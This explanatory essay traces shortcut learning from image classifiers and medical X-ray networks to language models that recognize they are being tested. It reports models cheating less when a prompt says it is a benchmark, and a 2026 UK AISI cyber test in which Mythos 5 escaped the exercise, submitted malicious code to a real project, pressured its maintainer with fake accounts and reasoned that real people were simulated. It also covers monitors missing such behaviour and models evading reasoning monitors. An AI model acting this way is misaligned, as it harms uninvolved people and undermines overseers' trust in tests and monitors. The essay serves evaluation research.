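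Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a real tank detector for aerial photographs in 1962–63, and Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group was already using a processing step that removed overall brightness from the pictures. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier and had suggested to the speaker that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion, and the essay suggests that people who repeated it may have gradually come to present it as a finding. The essay can't show that the talk was about Kanal's detector.

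Something very similar did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who had heard the story. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate. A map of the image regions that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects.

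### X-rays and horse pictures

Medical imaging has better-documented cases, with scores from before and after the change of source. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (John Zech and colleagues, 2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American sources. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only about 1 per cent of those images showed pneumonia.

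Another network could identify which of the two training sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This was useful for the pneumonia task because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of other images that do, and ties count as half, its AUC is

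$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

With 42,396 images from Mount Sinai and 112,120 from the NIH, *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A program given only each image's hospital could therefore have achieved most of the network's improvement over chance on held-out images.

They also tested this explanation by drawing samples in which the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When it was ten times as common at one source, the network's score rose on the held-out images but not in Indiana.

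During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers made such shortcuts likely by taking their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images but between about 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other sources. The networks relied partly on text markers at the edges of the X-rays and on the position of the patient's shoulders.

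DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital, the obvious remedy, may not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, a network that detects the patient's position will pass the external test without having learned anything about lungs. It might keep working until a hospital changes how it X-rays those patients.

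In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a set of photographs that researchers had used for years. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and one classifier identified those horses by the tag. It no longer reported a horse when the team removed the tag, and it reported one in a picture of a sports car when they pasted the tag onto it.

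This classifier was an older type that used hand-designed features. A deep neural network in the same study identified horses by the animals themselves, although it may have relied on the sky to recognize aeroplanes. On the held-out horse pictures, the older classifier scored about 80 per cent and the network about 82 per cent, so the scores barely reflected the difference in how they identified horses.

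### Medical networks in clinics

The X-ray studies used images that hospitals had already collected. In a *prospective* study, researchers choose the system and the plan before the patients arrive, so the test includes any problems that arise in an ordinary clinic.

Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses in Thailand using a network from Google that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the clinic had no dark room to take them in. An accuracy score calculated on gradable images leaves out these patients, who still needed someone to examine them.

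The network itself performed well when Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it prospectively on 7,651 patients in Thai clinics. It detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while eye specialists who read the images detected 85 per cent. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. This study measured how well the system graded, while the other Thai study measured how it fitted into the clinics' work, so their findings are compatible.

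Sweden's MASAI trial, which was more recent and much larger, also had a good result. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, a program rated the risk, and a second radiologist read only the X-rays with the highest ratings. Radiologists using the program detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44 per cent less reading to do.

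Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. In the results published in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the new method was not worse.

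These figures describe radiologists and a program working together in one country. No held-out score could have provided them, because radiologists may trust a program too much or too little. The figures don't show which features the program uses, so a change in equipment or patients could still affect its performance.

### Language models that can recognize a test

A language model can detect that it is being tested, much as a pneumonia detector can detect which hospital an image came from. Finite tests can't rule out that a model behaves well only when tested, so researchers now try to measure *evaluation awareness* (how well a model recognizes a test) and its effect on the model's behavior.

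The simplest way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, while people given the same task reached 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of a model carrying out a task with tools than on ordinary chats. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, notes that models could still distinguish tests from real use after explicit signs of a test had gone.

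In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a set of tests that checked whether models would sabotage safety research. It found that every model tested could, when prompted, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real usage. Two of the models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage, but the institute could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognized the test.

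A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Researchers therefore also search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for remarks about being tested. This misses anything the model doesn't write down, so some developers also look in its activations for signs that it has recognized a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes Anthropic's tests of the model. An AI investigator examined each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read the model's activations, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per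 cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

As Cheema points out, the card contains little information about what those choices were. The audit understates how often the model misbehaves elsewhere if recognizing a test made it more careful, and overstates it if the model concluded that nothing was at stake and became less careful. Readers can't tell from a rate of 43 per cent which way to correct the other results, or by how much.

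OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports increased signs of evaluation awareness.

Researchers can measure how a cue affects behaviour by changing the cue and keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line at the start of the prompt in some runs: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it.

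This is direct evidence that a test can make a model look more honest than it is. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Few real tests are so easy to recognize as tests. But Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across a set of such tasks, and then cheated on an ordinary programming problem whose scoring had loopholes. The average may therefore have been low partly because the model could easily recognize the tasks as traps.

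### The July 2026 test at UK AISI

Researchers rarely see what a model does when it treats a real situation as a test. In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

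In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 left the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people involved as simulated "personas". UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

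#### Telling the model that the target was real

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a person for part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run.

Each time the record of a long task outgrows a model's context, the model replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the maintainer.

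The added statements changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. With all 16, it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in 25 runs out of 25. By the calculation for tests with no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89 per cent. The attacks became rare only when the researchers also added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still continued in 3 runs out of 25.

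Mythos 5 would have scored well on a safety test made up of questions, even in the situation where it went on to attack. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

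The researchers also studied the reasons Mythos 5 gave for answering that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training process.

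#### How newer models differed

To test whether this behaviour was specific to one incident, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each challenge, the model started with a summary of failed attempts and had the chance to attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

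| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
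| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context before the run was due to end.

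Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also became much better at recognizing this kind of test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, although it identified that purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. The newer models mentioned it far more often, and in the replay experiment such remarks generally led a model not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the decline in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

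For GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, the 32 per cent figure could be an overestimate. In 89 per cent of runs, its chain of thought contained a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that treats a situation as fictional may do things it would not do to real people. But attacking someone outside the exercise broke the instructions even in a simulation.

#### What carries over to ordinary use

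These percentages don't estimate how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. All the tasks involved hacking, the safeguards were off, and earlier attempts had failed. The researchers also relied on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what determined their actions.

The incident does show that bad behaviour in a simulation can't be dismissed just because the model treated it as one. In July, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real. The same mistake can occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that found signs of a model treating its situation as a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. At that rate, a million sessions would include 7,600 with such signs. Most would presumably be harmless, but a model might take less care in them.

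### Tests that resemble use more closely

If a model responds to signs of a test, one way to make its score better evidence about ordinary use is to remove those signs, but this is hard. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* described an AI agent that the institute had placed in an isolated test environment. Despite attempts to hide the details, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

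Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Access to the real internet made the July test more lifelike, but it also let Mythos 5 reach people who had never agreed to take part. A safe replacement has to simulate the internet, and GPT-6 Astra usually detected that its results were simulated.

Developers could instead train a model to be less influenced by signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* applied this approach to small models that behaved badly only under certain conditions. During further training, a probe predicted the condition from the model's activations, and the program adjusted the model's weights to make the probe fail. The bad behaviour declined without a measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases it declined even though the probe could still identify the condition, and in others it returned as the researcher increased the pressure against the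 probe. The method also needs examples of both conditions, so cues missing from those examples could still affect the model.

#### Tests built from real usage

A developer can also take test items from records of ordinary use. One way is to cut a recorded conversation just before the model's reply and have a new model write the reply. The input is real usage up to that point. Each kind of item also appears as often as it does in practice, so the error bar on the score applies to the source that the developer cares about. Zech and colleagues' network would have done worse on a test made from X-rays from the hospital that planned to use it.

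The records describe how people used the previous model. People may give a more capable model longer or riskier tasks than those in the records. The method also works less well for a model that takes many actions, because the records don't show how the outside world would respond to the new model's actions. Someone has to simulate those responses, which brings back the original problem. Using people's conversations also raises privacy questions.

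#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers far more inputs than any test, including inputs that nobody anticipated. If a failure occurs once in every 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions would probably miss it, but ten million sessions of ordinary use would contain about 100 cases. A monitor that missed half of those would still find enough to study.

The same kind of search through records can uncover failures in tests and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one. After Claude models had reached real computer systems by mistake in other tests, the company checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search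 found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A monitor can't count failures that it doesn't detect. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor that checks actions, such as creating an account or connecting to an outside system, depends less on what the model writes about them.

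Monitoring also requires someone to find out the right answer. Mistakes in breast cancer screening can take years to appear, which is why the MASAI researchers had to wait for the interval cancers. A hospital that only counted how many X-rays its program flagged could miss a serious decline in accuracy. Because monitoring finds failures after they have happened, it works best when developers release a system to a small group first and can withdraw it quickly.
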